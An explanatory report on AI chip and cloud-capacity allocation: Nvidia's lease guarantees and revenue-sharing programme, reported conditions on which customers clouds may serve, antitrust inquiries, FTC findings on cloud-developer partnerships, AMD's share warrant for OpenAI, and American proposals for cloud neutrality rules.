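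Nvidia has announced a few individual allocations. Amazon will deploy another 2 million Nvidia chips over about two years from August 2026. Nebius will be the first customer for a new Nvidia system for running AI models. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026) notes that Nvidia has invested in Nebius, but that may have nothing to do with why Nebius is first. A supplier has good reason to send chips first to a cloud whose building and electricity are ready. However, Nvidia can influence which clouds are ready, because it guarantees the leases on some clouds' data centres.

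### Shares, guarantees and CoreWeave's unsold capacity

Kress told analysts that Nvidia owned no cloud and was "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud", where "sovereign" means a national AI project. But Nvidia does own parts of several clouds, including CoreWeave, in which it has held shares since 2023. By July 2026 it had invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion in AI clouds. *Huang* (Dina, 2026) takes this figure from an analysis by The Information, which also counted up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments for new data centres. Some of those commitments were to large customers that are not neoclouds.

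One kind of commitment is a lease guarantee. If a neocloud stops paying rent on its data centre, Nvidia has to pay the landlord, as Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) explains. Another is a promise to buy computing capacity. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an order, initially worth $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia, until April 2032, to buy any capacity CoreWeave has not sold to other customers. CoreWeave can therefore build data centres before it has found customers for all of their capacity.

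A guarantee from Nvidia can also lower the interest rate on a cloud's loans. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, report that CoreWeave paid about 5.9 per cent on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, compared with about 10 per cent on its unsecured bonds. They expected rates on loans guaranteed by Nvidia to fall between the two.

Suppose two neoclouds each spend $50,000 per chip, including other equipment, and borrow 75 per cent of it. If Nvidia's guarantee lets one borrow at 8 per cent while the other pays 10, the first saves $750 per chip in the first year, or about 9 cents for every hour the chip runs, even though Nvidia charges both the same price for chips.

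Neoclouds needed this help more in October 2026, when investors became wary of them. CoreWeave, Nebius and a third neocloud, IREN, lost 15 to 20 per cent of their market value in a week, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15 per cent, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, dropped a plan to raise up to $5.5 billion on the stock market. The Information then reported that Nvidia, already a shareholder, was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars more. A cloud that struggles to raise money elsewhere can't easily refuse Nvidia's conditions.

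In November Kress said Nvidia would prioritise helping clouds secure land, electricity and buildings, and was carefully considering which types of company to help. Choosing which clouds to finance is also a way of allocating chips, since a cloud needs a data centre to house them.

### The AI Compute Partnership

Nvidia announced its revenue-sharing programme, the AI Compute Partnership, on 1 July 2026. Nishball and colleagues describe the problem it was meant to solve. Lenders would finance a neocloud's chips if a hyperscaler or another company with strong credit had agreed to pay for them for about five years, but start-ups usually wanted contracts of a year or less. Few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and some of those demanded up to the full price in advance.

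Under the programme, Nvidia promises to rent part of a new data centre's capacity if the cloud cannot find other customers (a take-or-pay commitment). The cloud can show this promise to lenders. In return, Nvidia receives a share of the cloud's rental income, on top of what it earned by selling the chips.

The Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint carried, reported that Nvidia and the cloud company would first agree a base hourly rate for each chip to cover the cloud company's costs, including staff, the data centre and the chips' loss of value. Nvidia would then receive 50 per cent of any revenue above that rate. Nvidia has confirmed that it takes a share but has not published the percentage.

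Suppose the base rate is $2.00 per chip-hour and Nvidia pays the same rate for any capacity the cloud cannot rent out.

| | Customer pays $3.00 | Customer pays $2.40 | No customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above the base rate | $1.00 | $0.40 | none |
| Nvidia's share | $0.50 | $0.20 | none; Nvidia pays $2.00 |
| Cloud keeps | $2.50 | $2.20 | $2.00 |

Over a year, 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours. If customers rented all of them at $3.00 each, they would pay $262.8 million, of which the cloud would keep $219 million and Nvidia would receive $43.8 million. If the cloud found no customers, Nvidia would owe it $175.2 million.

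The arrangement also lets Nvidia lower one developer's price without changing the price of its chips. In the example, Nvidia could give up its 50 cents on the chips that Alder rents. The cloud could then charge Alder $2.50 instead of $3.00 and still keep $2.50. An inspector would have to compare Nvidia's share of the revenue from each customer to find this discount. None of the reports suggests that Nvidia has given one.

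Real contracts are more complicated, because the guaranteed price changes over time and each cloud negotiates its own terms. Nishball and colleagues give an example in which a customer pays $6.75 in the first year and the guaranteed price is $3.68. Nvidia takes 40 per cent of the difference, or $1.23, and the cloud keeps $5.52. They estimate that a cloud renting on one-year contracts would earn an annual return of 25.4 per cent with Nvidia's guarantee and 40.7 per cent without it. If Nvidia had to rent the capacity itself, the return would be around zero or slightly negative. These estimates suggest the programme would appeal mainly to clouds that could not borrow without it.

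By 26 July, Nvidia had made $36 billion of commitments under the programme, typically for six years. In a pricing example that Nishball and colleagues consider low, the guaranteed price averages $2.36 per chip-hour. At that price, $36 billion would rent about 290,000 chips for six years, far fewer than the 2 million in Amazon's latest order. The total had fallen to $32 billion by late October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. The drop could be good news, since Nvidia's commitment shrinks as clouds find other customers, but it could also mean that Nvidia signed few new deals after the summer.

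### The reported conditions on customers

The Journal reported on 27 August that Nvidia had told some clouds they could rent the chips only to approved customers. Nvidia also indicated that it preferred them to divide the capacity among several smaller AI companies rather than lease it all to one large customer. Some clouds objected that they should be free to choose their customers.

According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some Nvidia employees told current and potential partners that the programme might draw antitrust scrutiny. They also said that how far Nvidia could dictate its customers' business was a sensitive question. The sources said Nvidia had paused some deals the week before, though the Journal could not establish why.

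Nvidia replied that the programme was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* treated this as a denial but noted that the Journal had not claimed Nvidia had abandoned the programme. The report and the reply may both be accurate, since Nvidia could have paused some deals while continuing the programme. Nvidia did not address the claim about approved customers in its reply.

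Nishball and colleagues gave a different account in early July, writing that a neocloud was free to rent to anyone for any length of time. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that advises lenders on such loans, so they probably know the terms well but also have a commercial interest in the programme's growth. The two accounts may describe different contracts, or Nvidia may have added the condition later. Nvidia has publicly disclosed the commitments and the revenue share, but the approval requirement comes from the Journal's sources.

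### Wider access or control over who gets chips?

Nvidia said in its July announcement that the programme would open up computing power to start-ups, research organisations and regional AI companies. That could require a limit on large customers. Otherwise, a cloud could use Nvidia's guarantee to get a loan, then rent all the computing power to one leading developer to avoid the work of finding and serving many small customers.

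The revenue share makes this more tempting. Suppose one large developer offers $2.80 per chip-hour for all the capacity in the example, while ten small ones would pay $3.00. Without the revenue share, the cloud would earn 20 cents more by choosing the small developers. With it, the cloud would keep $2.50 instead of $2.40, a gain of only 10 cents, which might not cover the extra work.

Nvidia also has commercial reasons to prefer small customers. Unlike the hyperscalers, they are unlikely to design chips that compete with Nvidia's. They also tend to pay more, because they want short contracts. Nishball and colleagues put the price of a six-year rental at about $4.00 per chip-hour, compared with $6.75 for the first year of one-year rentals. With a guaranteed price of $3.68 and a 40 per cent share of anything above it, Nvidia would receive about 13 cents per chip-hour in the first year from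 the six-year customer and $1.23 from the one-year customer. The gap would narrow later as one-year prices fell. Whatever Nvidia's motives, start-ups that get chips still benefit from the wider access.

It is unclear from the first two partners whether small developers will benefit. Sharon AI, another Australian neocloud, is deploying up to 40,000 Nvidia chips under the programme. It has signed a five-year, $1.32 billion contract with one undisclosed AI developer, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). At $3.00 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 10,000 chips. Sharon AI expects to have more than 62,000 by mid-2027, so most of them could go to other customers.

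Firmus plans to install up to 170,000 chips in Batam, Indonesia. It expects $25 billion to $30 billion from committed customers over the first six years, according to CRN Asia's *NVIDIA and Firmus partner on AI infrastructure for Batam data center*. If all the chips ran for all six years, that revenue would equal $2.80 to $3.36 per chip-hour, so those customers may already have reserved much of the site's capacity. Whether the site helps small developers depends on who those customers are.

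The other reading is that Nvidia wanted to decide which developers could rent its chips, even after selling the chips to clouds. This would go further than the Express Cases, where the railways chose the express company but not the merchants who used it. Nvidia has invested in several AI developers, so it could gain by approving rentals to them and refusing rentals to their competitors. A cloud that had to ask for approval would also have to tell Nvidia who its customers were.

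Nvidia would lose very little by refusing a customer during a shortage, which is when a refusal harms the customer most. Suppose Birch offered $3.00 per chip-hour and Nvidia turned it down. If no one else wanted the chips, Nvidia would lose its 50-cent share and have to pay the cloud $2.00, though it could then use the chips itself. But if chips were scarce, an approved developer would probably take them at the same price, and Nvidia would lose nothing.

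Nvidia could spread its chips around without approving customers by name. It could limit each customer to a fifth of the capacity it supports, so that a cloud with 10,000 chips would need at least five customers to fill them. Approval by name could still help with export law, or with checking that a customer can pay. A list of the developers Nvidia had refused, with its reasons, would be the best evidence of how it used this power. If Nvidia approved developers it had invested in and refused similar ones it had not, that would strongly support the second reading.

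### Conditions outside the programme

Nvidia's reported conditions also apply to clouds that don't take its guarantees. Its sales and regional teams reportedly told clouds to rent at least 51 per cent of their chips to non-Chinese customers, though Nvidia has not confirmed this. A cloud with 10,000 chips could therefore rent at most 4,900 to Chinese companies. The rule applies worldwide but only to new deals, according to Tom's Hardware. One group in Singapore said it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, so some data centres may have to cut back.

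The condition can therefore affect which clouds get chips as well as which customers they serve. Singh reports that after the American remote-access rule took effect in November, chip sellers appeared to be seeking new buyers for chips they had meant for data centres with Chinese customers.

A cloud company can read the American rule and apply for a licence, but it can do neither when a salesperson gives it a spoken instruction. An inspector who examined only the written contracts would not find the condition. A supplier could also use spoken instructions to tell a cloud company which developers to favour for commercial reasons.

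### The Justice Department's inquiries

In the inquiry most relevant to equal access, US Justice Department officials have considered whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment and Groq chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* (October 2026). Groq is a chip company whose technology Nvidia obtained in a $20 billion deal in December 2025.

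Suppose Birch orders 10,000 chips and the supplier offers 6,000, or 8,000 if Birch also buys the supplier's networking equipment for $20 million. A competitor sells equally good equipment for $15 million, so Birch would be paying an extra $5 million to get 2,000 more chips, or $2,500 for each on top of the usual price. The invoice for the chips would still show the usual price. Here the customer would overpay the supplier, whereas the railways hid rebates by overpaying their customers for other services.

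However, Nvidia has good reasons to sell chips and networking equipment together. It designs them to work together, and its Rubin system combines them in a single rack. A customer that buys the whole system may also be easier to supply. An inspector could compare customers who placed similar chip orders at the same time, some with networking equipment and some without. If those who bought only chips waited much longer without a technical reason, this would suggest that Nvidia had made chip allocation depend on buying networking equipment. Emails or sales instructions that offered extra chips to customers who bought the equipment would be stronger evidence.

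The Justice Department is also investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid an antitrust review, two people familiar with the inquiry said in September. Groq called the deal a non-exclusive licence, but its chief executive and chief operating officer moved to Nvidia. The Indian Express reported that the department has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The two people said the department might fine Nvidia or find no wrongdoing, but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia said the deal was an example of the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs.

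In another inquiry, the department has asked how Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face for almost $13 billion would affect its competitors. Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing and testing AI models and also sells computing infrastructure. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will own a company that deals directly with many of the developers who rent its chips from clouds. Nvidia has said Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips.

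On 12 November Semafor reported, citing two administration officials, that Nvidia itself was under antitrust investigation. NDTV Profit noted that Semafor did not say what the investigation covered, so it is unclear whether it includes chip allocation or the conditions on clouds. None of these reports describes a finding that Nvidia broke antitrust law.

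## Cloud companies, chip makers and the AI developers they finance

Nvidia finances some of the cloud companies that buy its chips, and the largest cloud companies finance developers that rent computing power from them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI, and much of that money has come back as payment for cloud services. Since October 2025, the chip maker AMD has also offered two large customers its shares almost free if they buy enough chips. Such deals can be ordinary finance, but they can also lower one customer's effective price without changing any posted price.

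### How the FTC compiled its report

Much of what the public knows about the earlier deals comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can order companies to answer questions for a study even when it does not suspect an offence. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The companies supplied contracts and internal documents until September 2024, and FTC staff added public information up to January 2025.

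The FTC had to protect the companies' trade secrets, so staff usually reported that at least one cloud company had done something without saying which one. Staff took evidence only from the five companies, not from competitors or developers that had gone without chips, and they did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

### Investment that comes back as cloud spending

In each partnership, the developer promised to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, according to publicly reported figures collected in the report.

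| Partnership | Investment | Promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion |

FTC staff called this circular spending. Google's reported investment was less than Anthropic promised to spend with it, though Google still had to pay for the chips and electricity.

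Staff found internal documents suggesting that several of the companies may have seen the investment and the spending commitment as linked. One cloud company listed a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. However, at least one of the cloud companies has said publicly that the two were separate, because different teams handled them.

The developers also got discounts, some of them much larger than certain discounts the clouds advertised to everyone. Some advertised discounts were large too, such as Google's offer of about 56 per cent off some AI chips for customers who committed for three years. But staff did not study what the clouds privately charged other big customers, so the report cannot show whether Anthropic or OpenAI paid less than an independent developer with the same commitment would have paid, which is the comparison an equal-access rule would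 need.

### Exclusivity and inside information

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone. The FTC found restrictions on how developers could sell their models. At least one developer could not release a new model itself before its partner's cloud offered it, or attract customers by selling a substantially better model directly.

At least one cloud company could see how many customers bought models directly from its partner, and one tracked weekly revenue. One planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what infrastructure AI would need years ahead. Cloud companies have good reason to want forecasts, since they must build data centres before developers need them, but that doesn't give them a reason to know who buys a partner's models, especially when they sell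 competing ones. The waybills that railways agreed to send the South Improvement Company in 1872 would have given it a similar view of its competitors.

In early 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft had access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenAI's GPT-4. Amazon and Google did not have the same access to Anthropic's models.

Developers outside the partnerships may also reveal information to the cloud companies. Each of the three cloud companies runs a marketplace where customers can use models from many developers, and Microsoft's had nearly 1,700 models in mid-2024. Each company can see which models are popular in its marketplace and use that to decide what to build next.

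### Who waited for chips

In 2023 some developers waited months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. One cloud company wrote internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts and could not sign long contracts.

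Spending commitments can also encourage hoarding. Suppose Alder has promised to pay a cloud company $100 million this year and has used only $80 million worth. The next $20 million of computing costs it nothing extra, so it has little reason to release chips it barely needs, even if Birch would pay full price for them.

Ramzanali claims that one hyperscaler gave a large AI partner priority over a start-up, which goes further than the FTC's report. On the page he cites, staff wrote only that the partnerships' needs may at times have left too little computing power for other developers, including start-ups. That could happen without anyone deciding to hold back a particular company, for example if a cloud provider filled its largest contracts first and ran out of capacity before it reached the small ones.

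The problem continued after 2023. In 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting Nvidia chips to their own teams and to bigger customers. Even start-ups with well-known investors were struggling to find servers, and the servers still available cost more.

### More partners, and narrower exclusive deals

Microsoft announced in January 2025 that it would give up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and keep only a right of first refusal. It gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By then OpenAI had other suppliers. Ramzanali lists OpenAI as both a customer of CoreWeave and an investor in it.

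OpenAI has since made a narrower exclusive deal with Amazon. According to gentic.news, Amazon became the only outside cloud provider for OpenAI Frontier and will supply 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, its own AI chip. ABI Research describes Frontier as a platform for businesses to manage AI agents, and thinks the exclusivity will be hard for other clouds to match. OpenAI can buy computing from several companies, but a business that wants Frontier from an outside cloud has to use Amazon.

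Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) point out in *AI Neutrality* that by January 2026 Anthropic had money from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. With four investors, no single supplier can easily dictate terms to Anthropic. But smaller developers now compete with a company in which all three hyperscalers and the main chip maker have a financial interest.

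A developer may also find it hard to leave a supplier even when no contract requires it to stay. The law firm BCLP argues in *Where dependence sits* that lawyers can renegotiate a contract but cannot undo a model's technical dependence on one company's chips. The FTC's report has some evidence for this. OpenAI's published code suggests that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after their first deal. Amazon's software for programming its AI chips worked only with those chips, so a developer that switched to Nvidia would have had to rewrite part of its code.

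### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

Chip makers have begun to make similar deals directly with developers. In 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan that linked non-voting shares to very large chip purchases, according to BusinessGhana's *It isn't your imagination Google Cloud is flooding the zone*. AMD, a smaller competitor of Nvidia, instead offered its own shares to a customer.

According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant on 5 October 2025, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of 1 cent each. Buying all of them would cost $1.6 million. OpenAI can pay by giving up some of the shares instead of using cash. With AMD's shares at $200, it would give up 8,000 of the 160 million.

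According to the filing, OpenAI earns the shares in stages by buying AMD's chips, in quantities measured in gigawatts of electrical power. It earns the first batch once AMD has delivered 1 gigawatt of its MI450 chips. To get all 160 million shares, OpenAI and its authorised purchasers must buy 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600, and OpenAI must meet other technical and commercial conditions. OpenAI has until 5 October 2030 to use the warrant. It is obliged to buy only the first gigawatt.

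OpenAI's full warrant covers almost a tenth of AMD's existing shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*. AMD withheld the detailed schedule, so outsiders cannot tell how many shares come with each gigawatt of GPUs.

### How large the discount could be

AMD did not publish the price of the chips either, so any estimate of the discount needs assumptions. Suppose a gigawatt of chips costs $20 billion and OpenAI earns the same number of shares with each gigawatt. The table compares the discount if OpenAI buys only the first gigawatt and AMD's shares are worth $200 each with the discount if it buys all six and the shares are worth $600 each.

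| | 1 gigawatt, shares at $200 | 6 gigawatts, shares at $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chips | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| Shares earned | 26.7 million | 160 million |
| Value of the shares | $5.3 billion | $96 billion |
| Cost after the shares | $14.7 billion | $24 billion |
| Effective discount | 27 per cent | 80 per cent |

If a gigawatt cost $30 billion, the discounts would be 18 and 53 per cent. The larger figures depend on AMD's shares reaching $600 before the warrant expires. Nobody could count on that in 2025, so OpenAI must have valued the warrant at much less than $96 billion when it signed. But even the first case gives a larger discount than the 20 per cent in the invented example of Alder's rebate.

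For tax purposes, AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the warrant as a "sales discount or allowance" on the chips. The warrant's text also describes it as an incentive for OpenAI to make large purchases.

Neither a price list nor the invoices would show this discount, because OpenAI could pay the full $20 billion for the first gigawatt and receive the shares separately. AMD would issue new shares rather than pay cash, so its other shareholders would bear the cost. If OpenAI earned all 160 million shares, those shareholders would own about 91 per cent of the company instead of all of it. They may still gain overall. AMD's shares rose by as much as 37 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to Quartz, so investors evidently thought the orders were worth more than the new shares.

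The public learned of the warrant because AMD is a listed company and had to report a deal of this size. A privately owned supplier could make the same offer without disclosing it publicly.

### Purchases through other companies

OpenAI can also earn shares when an authorised third party buys the chips. A cloud company could pay AMD the full price and rent the chips to OpenAI, which would receive the shares. An inspector who checked the cloud company's invoice would see a sale at the usual price.

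This would be an ordinary discount through an intermediary if OpenAI used all the chips. If the cloud company rented some of them to Birch and those chips still counted towards OpenAI's total, OpenAI would gain from computing that its competitor used, as Standard Oil gained from drawbacks. AMD's similar warrant for Meta seems to rule out such a gain for Meta, because it counts third-party purchases only if they are for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates, according to the text of the filing on Boardroom Alpha. AMD's summary of the OpenAI warrant doesn't include this condition, but the supply agreement, which AMD did not attach, may contain one.

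### Who else could get these terms?

AMD gave Meta its warrant in February 2026. It too covers 160 million shares, requires purchases of 6 gigawatts and has a final price target of $600. This makes it harder to argue that AMD was favouring OpenAI over other large customers. But a small developer that needed only a tenth of a gigawatt could not reach the first milestone, just as few refiners could have matched the traffic required by the railway contract of 1872.

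AMD could not extend the offer to everyone either, because six customers with such warrants could end up owning more than a third of the company. A regulator that wanted to give smaller buyers an opt-in right could require AMD to pay them the same discount in cash, but would have to decide which share price to use to calculate it. A customer buying a tenth of a gigawatt would get about $530 million off a $2 billion order at $200 a share, and $1.6 billion off at $600.

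The warrant could also make it difficult for another chip maker to win OpenAI's later orders. Suppose OpenAI has bought 5 gigawatts of AMD's chips, AMD's shares have reached $600, and the sixth gigawatt is priced at $20 billion. OpenAI would receive AMD shares worth $16 billion for buying it, so a competitor with equally good chips would have to charge $4 billion to match AMD's offer. This would be more worrying if AMD were the dominant supplier, but Nvidia is, so a large discount from AMD may be the best way to give developers a second source of chips.

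### When a cash investment acts as a rebate

A supplier that invests cash in a customer gets shares in return, so the payment is not automatically a discount. Suppose a supplier buys $10 billion of new shares in Alder, and Alder spends $10 billion on the supplier's computing power at the posted price. If other investors would have paid $10 billion for the same shares, Alder has given full value for the money. If they would have paid only $7 billion, the supplier has given Alder $3 billion, a 30 per cent discount on the computing power.

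The best evidence would be the price that investors who sell nothing to Alder paid for similar shares at the same time. That evidence is imperfect, because those investors may pay more once they know that Alder has secured a supply of chips. An inspector could also ask whether Alder was free to spend the money elsewhere, and whether the supplier would have invested without the order. FTC staff could not tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI could have got the capital and computing power they needed without accepting the partnerships' other terms.

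A supplier with spare capacity can afford to overpay for shares in an AI developer that spends the money on its computing. If the supplier invests $10 billion, and the developer spends it on computing that nobody else wants, the supplier's net cost is only what it takes to provide that computing, say $6 billion. It would break even on shares worth $6 billion, while an outside investor who paid $10 billion for them would lose $4 billion. Similarly, El Paso's trading affiliate could outbid other companies because its payments stayed within the group.

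When chips are scarce, however, the supplier could have sold the same computing to Birch for $10 billion, so supplying Alder means giving up that full amount. Overpaying for Alder's shares then costs the supplier money. It may still overpay to learn from Alder's engineers or to keep Alder away from a competing cloud, and Alder may care more about getting the chips than about the price.

An investment at a fair price can also lead to favouritism later. If the supplier owns 20 per cent of Alder and gives it a $100 million discount, the supplier's shares in Alder could gain about $20 million in value, so the discount would cost the supplier only about $80 million. The same discount for Birch would cost it the full $100 million. Pipeline dividends had a related effect, though in that case the customers owned the supplier. FTC staff said that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might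 limit the computing power available to others, but did not report that any had done so because of its stake.

### Do new data centres need anchor customers?

A common defence of these deals is that lenders will not fund a new data centre until a large "anchor customer" has promised to use it. This is largely true of neoclouds, as Nishball and colleagues explained. A developer that makes such a promise reduces the cloud's risk and can fairly ask for a lower price.

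The argument is weaker for hyperscalers. Ramzanali notes that their parent companies have plenty of money and own other businesses that are large, dependable users of their clouds. Amazon can use a new data centre for its online shop, and Google for its search engine. One cloud company made much the same point about its AI partner in an internal document seen by the FTC. If the partner could not pay, the company wrote, it could resell the computing power or use it itself, and would at least recover what it had spent on construction and equipment.

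That confidence may have been reasonable during the shortage of 2023 and 2024. It would be less reasonable if demand for AI fell everywhere, because every cloud company would then be looking for new customers at the same time. OpenAI's later $250 billion promise to Microsoft is also far larger than anything in the FTC's report.

An anchor customer reassures a lender less when its money comes from the supplier. If Alder can pay for its data centre only because the cloud company has invested in Alder, the cloud company still bears most of the risk. The defence also explains a long contract, which helps to finance a building, better than it explains some other terms. The lender does not need the cloud company to know how many customers buy Alder's models, or Alder to delay its own releases until the cloud company has them.

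### Do early buyers earn their discounts?

An early buyer of a new chip takes a risk. OpenAI agreed to buy AMD's MI450 about a year before the first planned deliveries. If the chips are late or work badly, OpenAI could lose months, and adapting its software will cost money in any case. Early customers also help improve the product. One participant in the partnerships the FTC studied estimated that joint work on chip design had given the cloud companies more performance for their money.

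But AMD said in its announcement that OpenAI had already worked with it on two earlier chip series, the MI300X and MI350X. The risk should also be greatest for the first gigawatt, the only one OpenAI has to buy. By the sixth, both companies will know how well the chips work, and OpenAI will have had the chance to stop. If the shares were a discount for early risk, OpenAI would therefore get most of them at the start. AMD's published terms hold some back until OpenAI buys the last gigawatt and AMD's share price reaches $600, which looks more like a reward for volume and loyalty. AMD withheld the schedule that would show how much of the reward comes early.

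### Do suppliers compete for developers?

The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2025) counts more than 100 providers of computing power for generative AI. It finds that buyers often use several providers, some of the newer providers are more than doubling their revenue each year, and the inflation-adjusted price of processing power has fallen. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the policy research centre CERRE, also finds signs that AI could support lasting and intense competition, but warns of possible bottlenecks, such as access to certain data.

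The number of providers does not show how many can supply a cluster large enough to train a leading model. In the FTC's report, the big clouds were by far the largest source of money and computing power for Anthropic and OpenAI. The fall in prices is also only partly reassuring, because a newer chip can do more calculations per dollar even while its rent rises, as happened with Nvidia's B300.

Still, the leading developers have a choice of suppliers. Anthropic has taken money from four of them, and OpenAI has bought computing from several companies since Microsoft's exclusivity ended. Competition among suppliers probably gets both developers better terms, and AMD's warrant is an example.

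Competition between clouds helps small developers much less. A cloud can compete hard for Anthropic while charging a start-up the full price, just as the railway official Wicker favoured one grain dealer. During a shortage, the start-up may also have to wait, because the chips a cloud promises a large developer to win its business are no longer available to anyone else.

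## American proposals for cloud neutrality

Several American researchers have proposed a neutrality rule that would make cloud companies treat comparable customers alike. The most detailed version is a sample bill that Ramzanali published in September 2025. It would ban most hidden discounts on rented computing power but does not cover chip sales, so AMD could probably still give OpenAI shares for buying its chips. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the bill.

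### Separation, neutrality or both

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professors Narechania and Sitaraman discuss two main rules for cloud companies. Structural separation would stop a cloud company from also owning AI models or applications. A nondiscrimination rule would let it own them but require it to treat outside customers no worse than its own businesses.

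Narechania and Sitaraman think separation is easier to enforce than neutrality. To enforce separation, a regulator only has to find out whether the company owns a forbidden business. To enforce neutrality, it has to monitor prices and service, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to report a company they depend on. But a separated cloud could still favour one outside developer over another, so they see the two rules as complementary. They also suggest making chip designers and manufacturers serve customers equally while chips are scarce. That would apply directly to how Nvidia allocates its chips, which Ramzanali's bill would not cover.

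They do not expect existing antitrust law to require cloud neutrality. In one case they describe, AT&T sold wholesale internet lines to its competitors at high prices and its own retail service at a low one. The Supreme Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell the wholesale lines at all, and therefore no duty to put competitors on an equal footing.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls for rules and a dedicated regulator in *Engineering the Cloud Commons*. The regulator would audit cloud providers and ensure that they served everyone on fair, transparent terms. The plan would also require Amazon, Microsoft and Google to give up their cloud businesses. According to The Nation (2025), the institute found that the three companies charge customers different amounts for the same service. Ramzanali lists other calls for separation and neutrality, including two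 reports from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies.

In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) propose regulating the cloud first through the state commissions that already regulate electricity. They argue that computing power is easy to meter and that a cloud can offer everyone the same service. That is roughly true of chip-hours, but less so of cloud services as a whole, since Amazon's cloud alone advertises more than 350 products. They also say regulation effectively ended the railways' secret deals, but Standard Oil still benefited from secret rates after the laws of 1887 and 1903.

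### Net neutrality and its defeat in court

These proposals draw on net neutrality, which the law professor Tim Wu proposed in 2003. Net neutrality rules stop a broadband company from favouring some internet traffic over other traffic. The FCC has adopted and repealed such rules more than once. Its 2024 version banned broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful content, or speeding it up in return for payment, so a large video service could not have bought faster delivery than a start-up.

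The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the FCC's 2024 network neutrality rules ten days before most of them were due to take effect. On 2 January 2025 three judges unanimously set aside the whole order, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025). Free State Foundation's *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order* (2025) quotes the central holding that broadband companies offer only an "information service". The FCC had relied on its powers over telecommunications services. CFO Dive reported that the judges relied heavily on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told courts to interpret laws themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

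The judges ruled on what Congress had authorised, not on whether neutrality is good policy. But an agency that tried to impose cloud neutrality under an old law would probably face the same challenge, so supporters have good reason to want a new statute. Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, asked Congress to write net neutrality into law after the ruling, according to NRTC's *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FCC’s Title II Order*. States may also have some room to act, and California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018.

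Broadband is an imperfect model for computing power. At busy times, a broadband company can treat all traffic alike by delaying everything slightly, but a cloud company cannot do this when two developers each need an entire cluster. A cloud rule therefore also needs a method for allocating scarce chips, which Ramzanali's bill does not provide.

### What the sample bill would require

The bill covers any company that rents out computing hardware over a network, or offers tools for building and running software on that hardware. It sets no minimum company size, so it would apply to neoclouds as well as hyperscalers. Ramzanali argues that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and that new entrants should meet the same standards.

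It also covers anyone who owns, controls or has a "beneficial interest" in such a company. Control starts at 25 per cent of the shares, profits, assets or board seats. A beneficial interest means having access to competitively sensitive information or being able to affect strategic decisions, with or without owning shares.

A cloud provider could not discriminate among similarly situated users in access, price or quality. Price would include discounts, trials and any other practice that substantially affects what a user pays. The rule would also cover users that the provider owns, has invested in or partners with. Amazon, for example, could not give Anthropic a better price than a similarly situated independent developer.

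**Banned practices.** A cloud provider could not offer committed-spend discounts, other volume discounts, free credits, or bundles that combine cloud services with unrelated products. It could not charge customers for moving their data elsewhere. It also could not use private information about how customers use its cloud, except to provide or improve its cloud services. This last rule would stop a provider from studying its customers' use of AI models to decide which models to build itself.

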